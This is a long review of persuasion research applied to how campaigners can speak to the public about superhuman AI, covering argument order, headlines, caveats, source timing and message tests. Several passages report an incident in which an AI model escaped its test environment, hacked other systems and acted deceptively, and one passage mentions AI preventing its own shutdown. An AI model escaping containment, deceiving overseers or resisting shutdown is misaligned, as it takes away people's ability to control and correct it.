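Campaigners who begin with a familiar subject often hope that early agreement will make the audience more open to what follows. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments that tested a similar idea on 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Participants read about individual studies in favour of homeopathy and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo.

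In the first two experiments, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to end up rejecting homeopathy if they read the favourable studies first. But between the two texts, the researchers had asked them how trustworthy they found the science of homeopathy. In the third experiment, some groups answered this question only at the end. Reading the favourable studies first increased rejection by 18 percentage points when the question came between the texts, but the order made no significant difference when the question came at the end.

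A possible explanation is that people who had just called the science trustworthy found it harder to dismiss when it contradicted them. To copy this, a speaker could describe something AI researchers got right, ask listeners whether they trust those researchers, and only then describe what the same researchers expect from superhuman AI. Telling the story without asking the question might have no effect.

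In 2024 Xu and Petty got a different result in research that included messages about face masks. Participants were more open to the opposing side when their own view was acknowledged at the end of the message rather than the beginning. But Xu and Petty measured how open people said they were, while the homeopathy researchers measured whether people changed their minds. In the version with the acknowledgement first, the opening words also revealed that an argument for masks was coming, so participants knew where the friendly opening would lead. An audience that sees a speech about superintelligence on the programme also knows what a friendly opening will lead to.

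The order of arguments may not affect some people at all. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* reports an experiment using arguments about compulsory voting and genetic engineering, in which order affected readers with low verbal ability but not those with high verbal ability.

### When listeners leave before the end

Linne and colleagues propose that a message's overall effect is whatever opinion a person holds when they stop taking in information, though they have not yet tested this part of their theory thoroughly. If they are right, the opening decides what someone who leaves after one sentence thinks of the message, even if there is no primacy effect, because it is also the last thing that person hears.

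Order also changes how many people hear each sentence. Suppose 100 people start listening and a fifth of those remaining leave after each sentence, whatever its content. In the version that opens with "Superintelligence could arrive within ten years", all 100 hear this claim, 80 hear the definition, 64 hear about Go and 51 hear that experts disagree. In the version that opens with Go, 80 hear that experts disagree and only 64 hear that AI could far outdo the best human minds.

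If the trigger claim is right, more people will leave after "superintelligence" than after a remark about Go. Suppose 100 people hear a statement about superintelligence, half leave right after it, and a fifth of the rest leave after each later sentence. Only 32 will then hear a caveat that comes three sentences after the statement.

The better order therefore depends partly on what the speaker wants people to hear. Opening with superintelligence gets the claim to the most people, even if many of them leave immediately. Opening with Go gets both the claim and its caveat to 64 people, compared with 51 or 32, partly because that version is one sentence shorter. These figures are invented, and the classic experiments on primacy and recency can't supply real ones because they measured the opinions of people who received both sides.

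## Can a later qualification repair a bad first impression?

A later qualification can usually repair part of a bad first impression. Readers who read past a misleading headline correct much of what it suggested, and people take in objections at the end of an argument. But many people never read or listen that far, and those who do may forget within weeks why they distrusted a speaker. Raising an objection without answering it also tends to weaken the message. Except for one informal poll about the danger from AI, this evidence comes from research on other subjects.

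### Caveats that nobody reaches

A newspaper article about superintelligence may not mention its caveats until several paragraphs below the headline, and many people who share the article will not have seen them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) reports that, across more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, people shared the link without clicking on it first about 75% of the time. Penn State, whose researchers led the work, says this suggests that users tend to read only headlines and blurbs. However, some of them may have read the article elsewhere, and those who did click may not have read to the end.

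People were more likely to share political content without clicking on it when it was extreme or matched their own views. If AI news spreads the same way, people who share an alarming headline without reading the caveats will often already agree with it. A sceptic may then hear the claim from a friend without the caveats.

### Headlines that mislead people who read on

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, found that a headline can mislead even people who read the whole article. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes their first experiment, in which 51 students read invented stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent rise and a larger long-term fall. In a quiz afterwards, students who had seen a headline about the fall, such as "Downward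 Trend in Burglary Rate", got 58% of the answers right, while those who had seen one about the rise got 46%.

StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) reports that the students with the misleading headline still drew sound conclusions from these factual stories, because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to correct for it. With opinion pieces, the headline did not affect what students remembered, but it did affect their reasoning. A warning about superhuman AI is more like an opinion piece than a report on burglary figures, so its readers might remember that experts disagree yet still reason as if the headline were the whole story.

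Ecker and colleagues think that a headline steers readers towards one interpretation, and that readers then struggle to update their memory. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo, Lun and colleagues measured how much reading the article corrects the misunderstanding a headline causes. They showed people an accurate or an exaggerated headline, either alone or with the full article, and then asked them three factual questions.

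Their first experiment, with 629 Americans, seems to support the blocking claim, that an early rejection keeps people from taking later qualifications into account. The exaggerated headline was "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", and the article explained that the increase in risk was modest. Among people who saw an accurate headline, those who also read the article scored 0.73 points higher out of 3. Among people who saw the exaggerated headline, reading the article made almost no difference to the score.

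The second experiment, with 1,674 people and three other articles, had a different result. One accurate headline said that researchers had eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice, while the exaggerated version left out the percentage. Among people who read only a headline, those who saw an exaggerated one scored about 0.55 points lower than those who saw an accurate one. Among people who read the full article, the gap was 0.19 points, about two-thirds smaller. The article helped people with the exaggerated headline more because they had more to correct.

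The larger experiment is the better evidence, and it suggests that readers take in later information but that it does not fully repair the first impression. The type of headline did not affect how much people felt at risk in either experiment. Both experiments also tested exaggeration, and neither measured whether readers had rejected the headline as absurd before they read on.

### Do people believe a claim before they doubt it?

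The psychologist Daniel Gilbert thought that people's first response to a claim is to believe it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) took this idea from the philosopher Spinoza, who thought that understanding a sentence already involves accepting it, and that marking it as false takes a further step. Descartes, by contrast, thought people could hold an idea in mind first and judge it afterwards.

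To test this, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they were learning Hopi words. The students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was nonsense. After most sentences, the computer displayed "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded less than a second later, and the students had to press a button at once, which interrupted their thinking.

Interruption barely affected memory for true sentences, which students later identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false sentences, the rate fell from 55% to 35%, and students more often remembered them as true. Students seemed to need a moment to think about the label "false", and the tone interrupted them. In later experiments described in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), distracted people believed false information about a criminal defendant and used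 it when deciding on a punishment. People short of time also believed false information about a college student and used it when judging how much they liked the student.

If claims about superhuman AI work the same way, a distracted listener will believe the claim and miss the caveat. Someone cooking dinner with the radio on might miss the word "could" and believe that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. That listener would be misinformed, but this is the opposite of rejecting the claim early.

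However, a sentence about a twyrin is neither plausible nor implausible, while many people find superhuman AI hard to believe. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to store as false from the start. This is some of the closest evidence for early rejection, though Ford and Nadarevic (2025) describe the reversal for implausible statements as only a trend.

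Other researchers doubt that people accept even plausible claims automatically. Street and Kingstone (2016) argue that people under pressure are undecided and guess "true" when an experimenter makes them choose. When people could say they were unsure, the bias toward "true" disappeared. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing and found that their 208 participants remembered "true" and "false" labels on advertising claims equally well. *Processing of veracity cues*, by contrast, reports that people more often misremembered false details as true, as Gilbert would predict.

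A speaker therefore can't assume that listeners will at first believe a claim about superhuman AI, or that they will at first reject it. Their first reaction may depend more on how plausible they already find the claim than on any general rule. A caveat is also weaker than the word "false", and these experiments did not test whether people remember caveats such as "perhaps" or "if present trends continue".

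### When to say who is speaking

Sometimes the later information is about the speaker, as when listeners learn at the end of a talk that the person who warned them about superintelligence works for an AI company. In 1987 Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments that compared naming the source before a message with naming it afterwards. The speaker's credibility mattered less when the source was named afterwards.

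Whether a speaker gains or loses by the delay also depends on whether the audience already agrees with the message.

| Speaker | Audience already agrees | Audience does not already agree |
|---|---|---|
| More credible | Gains from delay | Loses from delay |
| Less credible | Loses from delay | Gains from delay |

The right-hand column is what most people would expect. A respected scientist addressing doubters should give her credentials first, while a speaker they distrust does better if they hear the argument first. The left-hand column is more surprising. When the audience already agrees and knows the source from the start, the less credible speaker usually has the advantage. Perhaps supporters leave the case to a speaker they trust, but think of their own arguments when someone unreliable is making it.

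The timing had a large average effect of 0.75 standard deviations. With an effect this size, if half of one group were above some level of agreement, about 77% of the other group would be. But this average ignores the direction of each effect, so chance differences inflate it.

In talks about AI, the best time to identify the speaker depends on how the audience sees them. Geoffrey Hinton should tell sceptics who he is before he begins, unless they suspect his motives. A company researcher might do better with the same sceptics by explaining the danger before naming their employer, but this is seldom practical because a host or programme usually introduces the speaker. Listeners who learn late who the speaker works for may also feel deceived.

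### Doubts about a speaker can fade

A speaker who loses an audience's trust may still have influenced them. During the Second World War, researchers found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. They called this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. Later researchers studied it with discounting cues, which are reasons to distrust a message, such as an unreliable source or a note that its conclusion is false.

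Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results from groups given discounting cues and compared them with results from other groups. The table shows how much agreement with the message changed between the first measurement and a second one, on average more than two weeks later.

| What people received | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
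| A message alone | −0.11 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Trusted messages lost some of their effect over time, while distrusted ones did not. But distrusted messages did not generally become more persuasive, since agreement with them rose no more on average than it did among people who had received no message.

Agreement did rise over time under narrower conditions. It rose by about 0.25 standard deviations when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and had been able and motivated to think about the arguments. It did not rise when they learned the reason before the message. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues had earlier produced the effect reliably when people noted the important arguments, learned the reason for distrust after the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the speaker was.

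In one study, people read an argument about a four-day working week and then a note that cast doubt on it. At first they agreed with the argument no more than people who had not read it, but their agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. The argument had persuaded them, and the note only suppressed the effect temporarily. Researchers have explained this kind of delayed persuasion by assuming that the message and the doubt fade at different speeds, with the material people receive first lasting longer, as in Miller and Campbell's trial experiment.

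The same analysis gives some evidence that people don't completely reject a message they distrust. Right after receiving a message with a discounting cue, people agreed with its position 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had received no message. At the later measurement, the difference was 0.30. However, most participants were students, and most topics had few consequences for them, so their doubts may have mattered less than they would in an argument about AI.

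If a critic says after a talk on superintelligence that the speaker's employer profits from such warnings, listeners may discount the talk that evening. But those who followed its arguments closely could find it more convincing a few weeks later. If the critic speaks before the talk instead, the doubt will probably last.

Caveats might fade in the same way. A listener could leave a talk with both the claim and the closing remark that experts disagree, and later remember only the claim. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, similarly reports that the warnings helped only briefly. The closest test with caveats is from 1963, when an experimenter put reservations inside the text of two messages, one about finding oil and one about life expectancy. Over time, agreement fell slightly for the oil message and rose for the life expectancy message, but neither change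 could be distinguished from zero. If caveats fade when they come last, a speaker who wants people to remember a claim accurately should attach the caveat to the claim, as in "there is perhaps a one in five chance that".

### Objections with and without an answer

A two-sided message includes arguments against its own conclusion. It is refutational if it also rebuts them. For example, a speaker who says AI could escape human control might add that some people expect to be able to switch it off. This makes her message two-sided, and it becomes refutational if she also explains why a capable system might prevent this.

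In 1999 O'Keefe compared one-sided messages with messages that raise an objection and either answer it or leave it unanswered. PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* says the comparison covered 107 studies from 50 years of research, with 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, messages that answered an objection were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages, though people found them about as credible. Another meta-analysis also found that answering an objection helps and leaving it unanswered hurts.

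The effects are likely to be modest. Researchers pooled 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to write a message, including this one. For a typical choice, the average correlation with how persuasive the message was came to about 0.10. A correlation of this size could mean that 55% of one group agreed with the message, compared with 45% of an otherwise identical group. The results also varied so much between messages that the better option on average can easily do worse in a particular case.

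These results suggest that a speaker who adds a caveat such as "experts disagree about how far AI will get" should also give a reason to take the danger seriously anyway. The speaker might say that experts also disagreed about Go shortly before a computer beat the best players, or that a modest chance of a catastrophe justifies preparing for it. Listeners who hear only the caveat have to work out for themselves why the argument still holds. Speakers can't answer every objection, though, and some have no good answer.

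### What happened when a poll listed the counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a poll by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who had collected ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know what the American public thought of them. They polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one argument, said how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

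In the first round, each argument came with unanswered counterarguments. One argument was that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI "species" with greater abilities would dominate humans. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. After reading an argument and its counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people had raised or lowered their estimates at random, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

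In the largest round, without counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding a control argument unrelated to danger. This is much weaker evidence that the arguments worked, because random movement would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

The contrast fits O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections make a message less persuasive. It also counts against the blocking claim, because people who had just read that AI could end human control still took account of the objections printed underneath. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds, one with only about 40 people, rather than randomly assigning who saw counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response,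 which would have tested whether answering the objections restores the argument's effect.

The control argument raises doubts about the whole exercise. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was third worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. One participant who saw a real argument rated it 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. People who call a message compelling don't necessarily mean that it changed their mind.

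The answer format also mattered. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower estimates before reading anything. Young suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A small shift after a message may therefore reflect the answer format as well as the message.

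The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. The argument was that experts put a substantial probability on human extinction, for example 5%. But the mean estimate among people in the poll had started at 24%, and the median at 11%. The commenter thought that people had moved towards the experts' number, which for many of them meant moving down. The formula from social judgement research would predict the same, since a message pulls listeners towards its own position whether that is above or below theirs. A speaker who quotes 5% to show that the danger is serious may therefore reassure listeners whose own estimates were higher.

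The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to build dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent did less well. But the largest round had only about 45 people for each argument, so the ranking could easily change in another poll.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers sometimes leave out caveats because they fear that expressing doubt will make them look unreliable. O'Keefe found that messages that raised objections without answering them lost persuasiveness but not credibility, which suggests that this fear is exaggerated.

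More direct evidence comes from five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020, with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and the source only slightly less. Most of this loss of trust came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, while giving a numerical range had little effect.

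The kind of uncertainty may matter as well. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on science communication in the same year and found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Qualifying a claim about superhuman AI with "researchers' estimates run from 1% to 20%" may therefore do less harm than qualifying it with "experts disagree". But a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist is less certain than an immigration figure, and listeners may treat a range for it as a guess.

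Speakers can be uncertain about a forecast and still be clear about what they want people to conclude. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) discusses speakers who give all their arguments but leave the conclusion unsaid, hoping to persuade more people. Experimenters have tested this, for example with AIDS advertisements that included or omitted an explicit recommendation to use condoms. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) reports that in meta-analyses an explicit conclusion generally persuades better, though one advertising experiment found the opposite. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI can therefore give that figure and still say plainly that governments should act on it.

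## Which opening works better, present harms or superhuman AI?

When people have to choose between messages about AI, they prefer those about jobs and children to those about extinction. But none of the tests behind this result varied the order of topics within a message, so they don't show whether a speaker should raise present harms first. Most of this research was done by organisations that want stronger regulation. They mainly wanted to know what would move people to support or demand rules for AI, which people can do without believing that superhuman AI is possible.

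### Jobs and children beat extinction

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Using a method called MaxDiff, they showed each person 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set.

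Jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did very well. Weapons had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. The claim in the paper's summary that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics" is slightly exaggerated, since it came last or second last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

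Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower a theme's average a lot. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did very badly, and without it the theme's average would have been about zero. Wording may also have lowered the average for existential risk, although a message's theme generally mattered more than how the researchers presented it.

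A simple way to calculate a MaxDiff score is to take the number of times people pick a message as most compelling, subtract the number of times they pick it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they see it. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once. The numbers below are invented.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
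| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores add up to zero because each person picks one best and one worst message. So unless every message ties, some must score below zero, even if all four convince everyone. If these 100 people all believed that AI could cause extinction and would sign a petition about any of the four subjects, the table could look the same. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the real test, so chance probably had little effect on the scores, but they still only measure how the messages compare with each other.

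Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. A woman might pick extinction as least compelling because she doesn't believe it, because she can't see what a petition would do about it, or because she worries more about her job. She rejects the idea only in the first case. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a January survey in which 69% of Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans, and 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial. Extinction could therefore score low on MaxDiff even if many people worry about superhuman AI.

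The test is also weak evidence about speeches, because people compared single messages side by side. Nobody heard about jobs first and extinction second, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would have stopped listening. The result is a good reason not to choose extinction as a petition slogan, but it doesn't show that opening with extinction would spoil a speech that then turned to jobs.

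The Seismic Foundation ran the test with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to press politicians to regulate AI. They hope that independent audits, safety tests before release and other rules introduced because of everyday harms will later help prevent catastrophes too. But they accept that public pressure could lead only to small measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

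Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What moved British readers to act

A British trial more directly measured how willing people were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, describes the trial. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran it in March with 3,467 adults. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14.

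The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores the harms relative to each other. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act on it. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Messages about extinction therefore did badly in both countries, but messages about jobs did less well in Britain than the American test might suggest. The two results may not conflict, because the MaxDiff test had no environmental theme. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's request for $52,750 in funding, proposed message experiments in both countries and a workshop for practitioners.

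The founder concludes that campaigners who want to mobilise the public should begin with harms close to people's lives, and expects the audience to learn more from there. For example, a parent worried about AI companions may come to see that nobody can reliably make them safe for children, and then think about what this implies for other AI systems. The trial compared topics, however, and did not test whether people take this further step.

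One reader's comment under the post suggests why they might not. The reader thinks people massively exaggerate the risk of extinction and would not join a movement concerned only with that risk, but would join one about the harms already visible. An opening about present harms would keep this person listening, but it would not by itself give them a reason to change their mind about extinction when the speaker got to it.

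### From present problems to catastrophe

The research firm Engagious tested a message that goes from present harms to catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus-group dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

Engagious expected that a speaker should start with people's current worries about AI, use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. After both rounds, it recommended this order:

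1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** a recent incident involving an AI model.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. **Regulation:** measures such as government safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

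In the first round, the argument about catastrophe rested on warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer saw the future problems as implausible fearmongering.

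The first round's failure may be better evidence about order than the second round's success. Engagious planned from the start to open with current problems, so the conservatives had probably heard about those before they reached the warnings. If so, a familiar opening was not enough to make catastrophe believable to them. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that a different order or wording would avoid losing listeners. The conservatives seem to have needed better evidence at the point where they began to doubt.

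The incident probably helped, but Engagious changed other things at the same time. In the second script, it added an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Focus groups are also small and don't represent the whole country, and Engagious published no scores showing how large the effect was.

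Neither round included a group that heard about catastrophe first, so the tests could not show whether the order mattered. Turning a dial may also have weakened any effect of the opening, as rating each skill seemed to do in the frisbee experiment.

None of these tests kept the text fixed and moved only the mention of superhuman AI. Researchers could do this with four versions of the Engagious script. Two would begin with current problems and two with future ones, and in each pair, one version would cite the incident and the other the company heads. If the incident helped equally in both orders, and the order made no difference, speakers could worry less about when to mention catastrophe and more about how to support the claim.

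A real incident, such as an AI model escaping its test environment, shows that people can fail to contain AI, but it doesn't show that AI will outdo the best human minds. A careful listener could accept the story and still doubt that superhuman AI is coming.

Some speakers may not need listeners to believe in a catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked the general idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures. A campaigner who only wants a law on incident reports could therefore leave out superhuman AI, but one who wants people to prepare for superhuman AI has to mention it.

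Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed the safety message. Participants did not believe many of its claims that AI would transform health, longevity, food production and the economy. So they may have doubted the first-round warnings partly because they doubt any large claim about AI without a convincing example. Engagious names no client, but it was looking for a story that would win support for safety rules.

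### Admitting that it sounds like science fiction

The second Engagious script acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" side of AI risk. Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that this acknowledgment gave participants a familiar reference point.

They may also have talked about films only because the script had. Still, they made the references in the round where people took the danger more seriously, which suggests that a listener can think of *The Terminator* without dismissing the warning.

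The admission resembles an objection that a speaker raises against their own message. In research on other subjects, raising such an objection usually helps only if the speaker also answers it. The script included an answer because it described a real event. For example, a speaker might say, "This sounds like the plot of a film, but an AI model has already escaped from its test environment." Without the real event, the admission would only give listeners a reason to laugh.

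Even with an answer, the tactic could backfire by suggesting a comparison people had not thought of. Engagious did not test the same script with and without the admission, so its effect is unknown. The tactic probably makes most sense for audiences who are likely to think of films anyway.

### Fear, hope and belief that regulation works

In an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger found that a frightening message about AI raised people's estimates of the danger more than a hopeful one did. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear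 to hope.

Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among people who read the fear article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was about a third of the control group's.

This last result counts against the idea that frightening messages make many people dismiss the risk. If they did, the fear article should have increased the share who called the risk extremely low. However, readers found this article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear it caused.

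Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. The hope article increased it most, but the differences among the three could have been due to chance. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, but belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. The hope article apparently helped because it made regulation seem more effective and was more credible, not because it made readers feel hopeful.

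The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them. Frightening listeners may therefore help a speaker who wants them to take the danger seriously, but a speaker who wants a new law should also explain why it would work.

The study can't firmly support this advice. It used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. Roniger measured whether people believed that regulation would work but did not vary this belief independently, so the belief may not have caused their support. The mixed article put fear first, so she could not tell whether the opposite order would have worked better. Roniger also found it hard to make solid recommendations from the study alone. Lightspeed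 Grants helped fund the study.

### A message meant to calm fears of a takeover

The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, wants to draw attention away from existential risk. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. It also recommends pointing out the people who build and use AI, explaining how AI echoes and amplifies society's biases, discussing who has power over it, and appealing to justice.

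The FrameWorks Institute's research involved 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024, including 7,867 in three survey experiments, none of which tested a message about superhuman AI. The messages that were tested had modest effects. According to the institute's description of its methods, two texts about the people behind AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with a control group that read no message, though one of these effects was only marginally significant. A text about AI echoing society's biases had no significant effect on people's understanding that biased generative AI causes harm, but a version that also mentioned power increased that understanding by 6.5%.

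In interviews and group discussions, however, some participants argued that AI thinks on its own and could one day take over human society. They then read the recommended explanation, and its statement that AI has no consciousness seemed to reassure them. FrameWorks Institute researchers considered this a success because they wanted people to focus on problems people could control, such as discrimination in policing, health care and child welfare.

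The same opening could make superhuman AI harder to discuss, because someone who has just heard that AI only finds patterns may be less likely to believe it could outdo the best human minds. The reassurance is also a weak argument, since a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to outperform people or escape their control. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, for example, depended on what the machine could do, not on whether it had experiences.

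The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners published in August, advises against opening with AI as "an unstoppable force beyond human control" and against describing harm as inevitable. Its sample message starts by defining AI, moves to inequality and the harm AI can do, and ends with the point that people can choose differently through public oversight.

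The survey experiments don't test this order, because they compared people who read a message with people who read none. FrameWorks also advises speakers to define AI before saying that it isn't conscious, but none of its test texts reversed that order. The surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT, and people with several more years' experience of AI may react differently.

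A speaker can follow the advice about inevitability and still mention superhuman AI in the first sentence. "Superintelligence is coming" sounds as if nobody has a choice. "Companies are trying to build AI that outdoes people at everything, and governments can stop them" shows who is responsible and suggests that regulation could work. Roniger's results give some reason to prefer the second wording for winning support for regulation, but neither she nor FrameWorks compared sentences like these.

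The FrameWorks Institute names no funder for the research. Its toolkit is for advocates and policy leaders and ends with advice for "progressive movements", so the toolkit is meant to build support for social justice and public oversight as well as to explain AI.

### When a message about jobs implies superhuman AI

An opening about jobs, a familiar subject, can still make a claim almost as large as one about superintelligence. Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages for Democrats, gives the example of a video that begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." AI that could do that would have to match or outdo people at a very wide range of tasks.

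The video then promises that anyone who loses a job to AI will get a new one, with protected income, health care and housing, and that corporations and billionaires will pay for it. Blue Rose Research pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that combined AI with populist messages of this kind increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

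This measures support for a party, so viewers may have liked the promise of a guaranteed job without believing the forecast. The average for a group of videos also doesn't show how well this one did. But if its opening is typical of the group, viewers can hear an extraordinary claim about AI in the first sentence and still respond well to the rest.

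## What happened when campaigners spoke openly of superintelligence?

Some campaigners have ignored the advice to open with jobs or children and have talked to politicians about superintelligence and extinction from the start. More than a hundred UK lawmakers have since signed a statement that mentions both. Open talk of extinction can win political support, though nobody has shown that it wins more than a milder message would. This evidence is about AI, unlike most research on message order, but it comes largely from campaigners describing their own work.

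### Soares's case for speaking without embarrassment

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people quickly notice when a speaker is embarrassed. He says listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents the threat as obvious and serious.

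Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one thinks the real problem is, not being rude or loud. His example of cowardice is someone who fears superintelligence but says only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. A speaker can still tell a senator he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap.

Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians learn to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests gained nothing by being cautious with this official, but he already held the view they were hiding.

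Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. Soares may have forgotten some failures, because his table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

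The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. He doubted that the current path would lead to extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. He weighed the argument despite the title, but someone who agrees to read an advance copy is already more willing to hear the authors out than most listeners would be.

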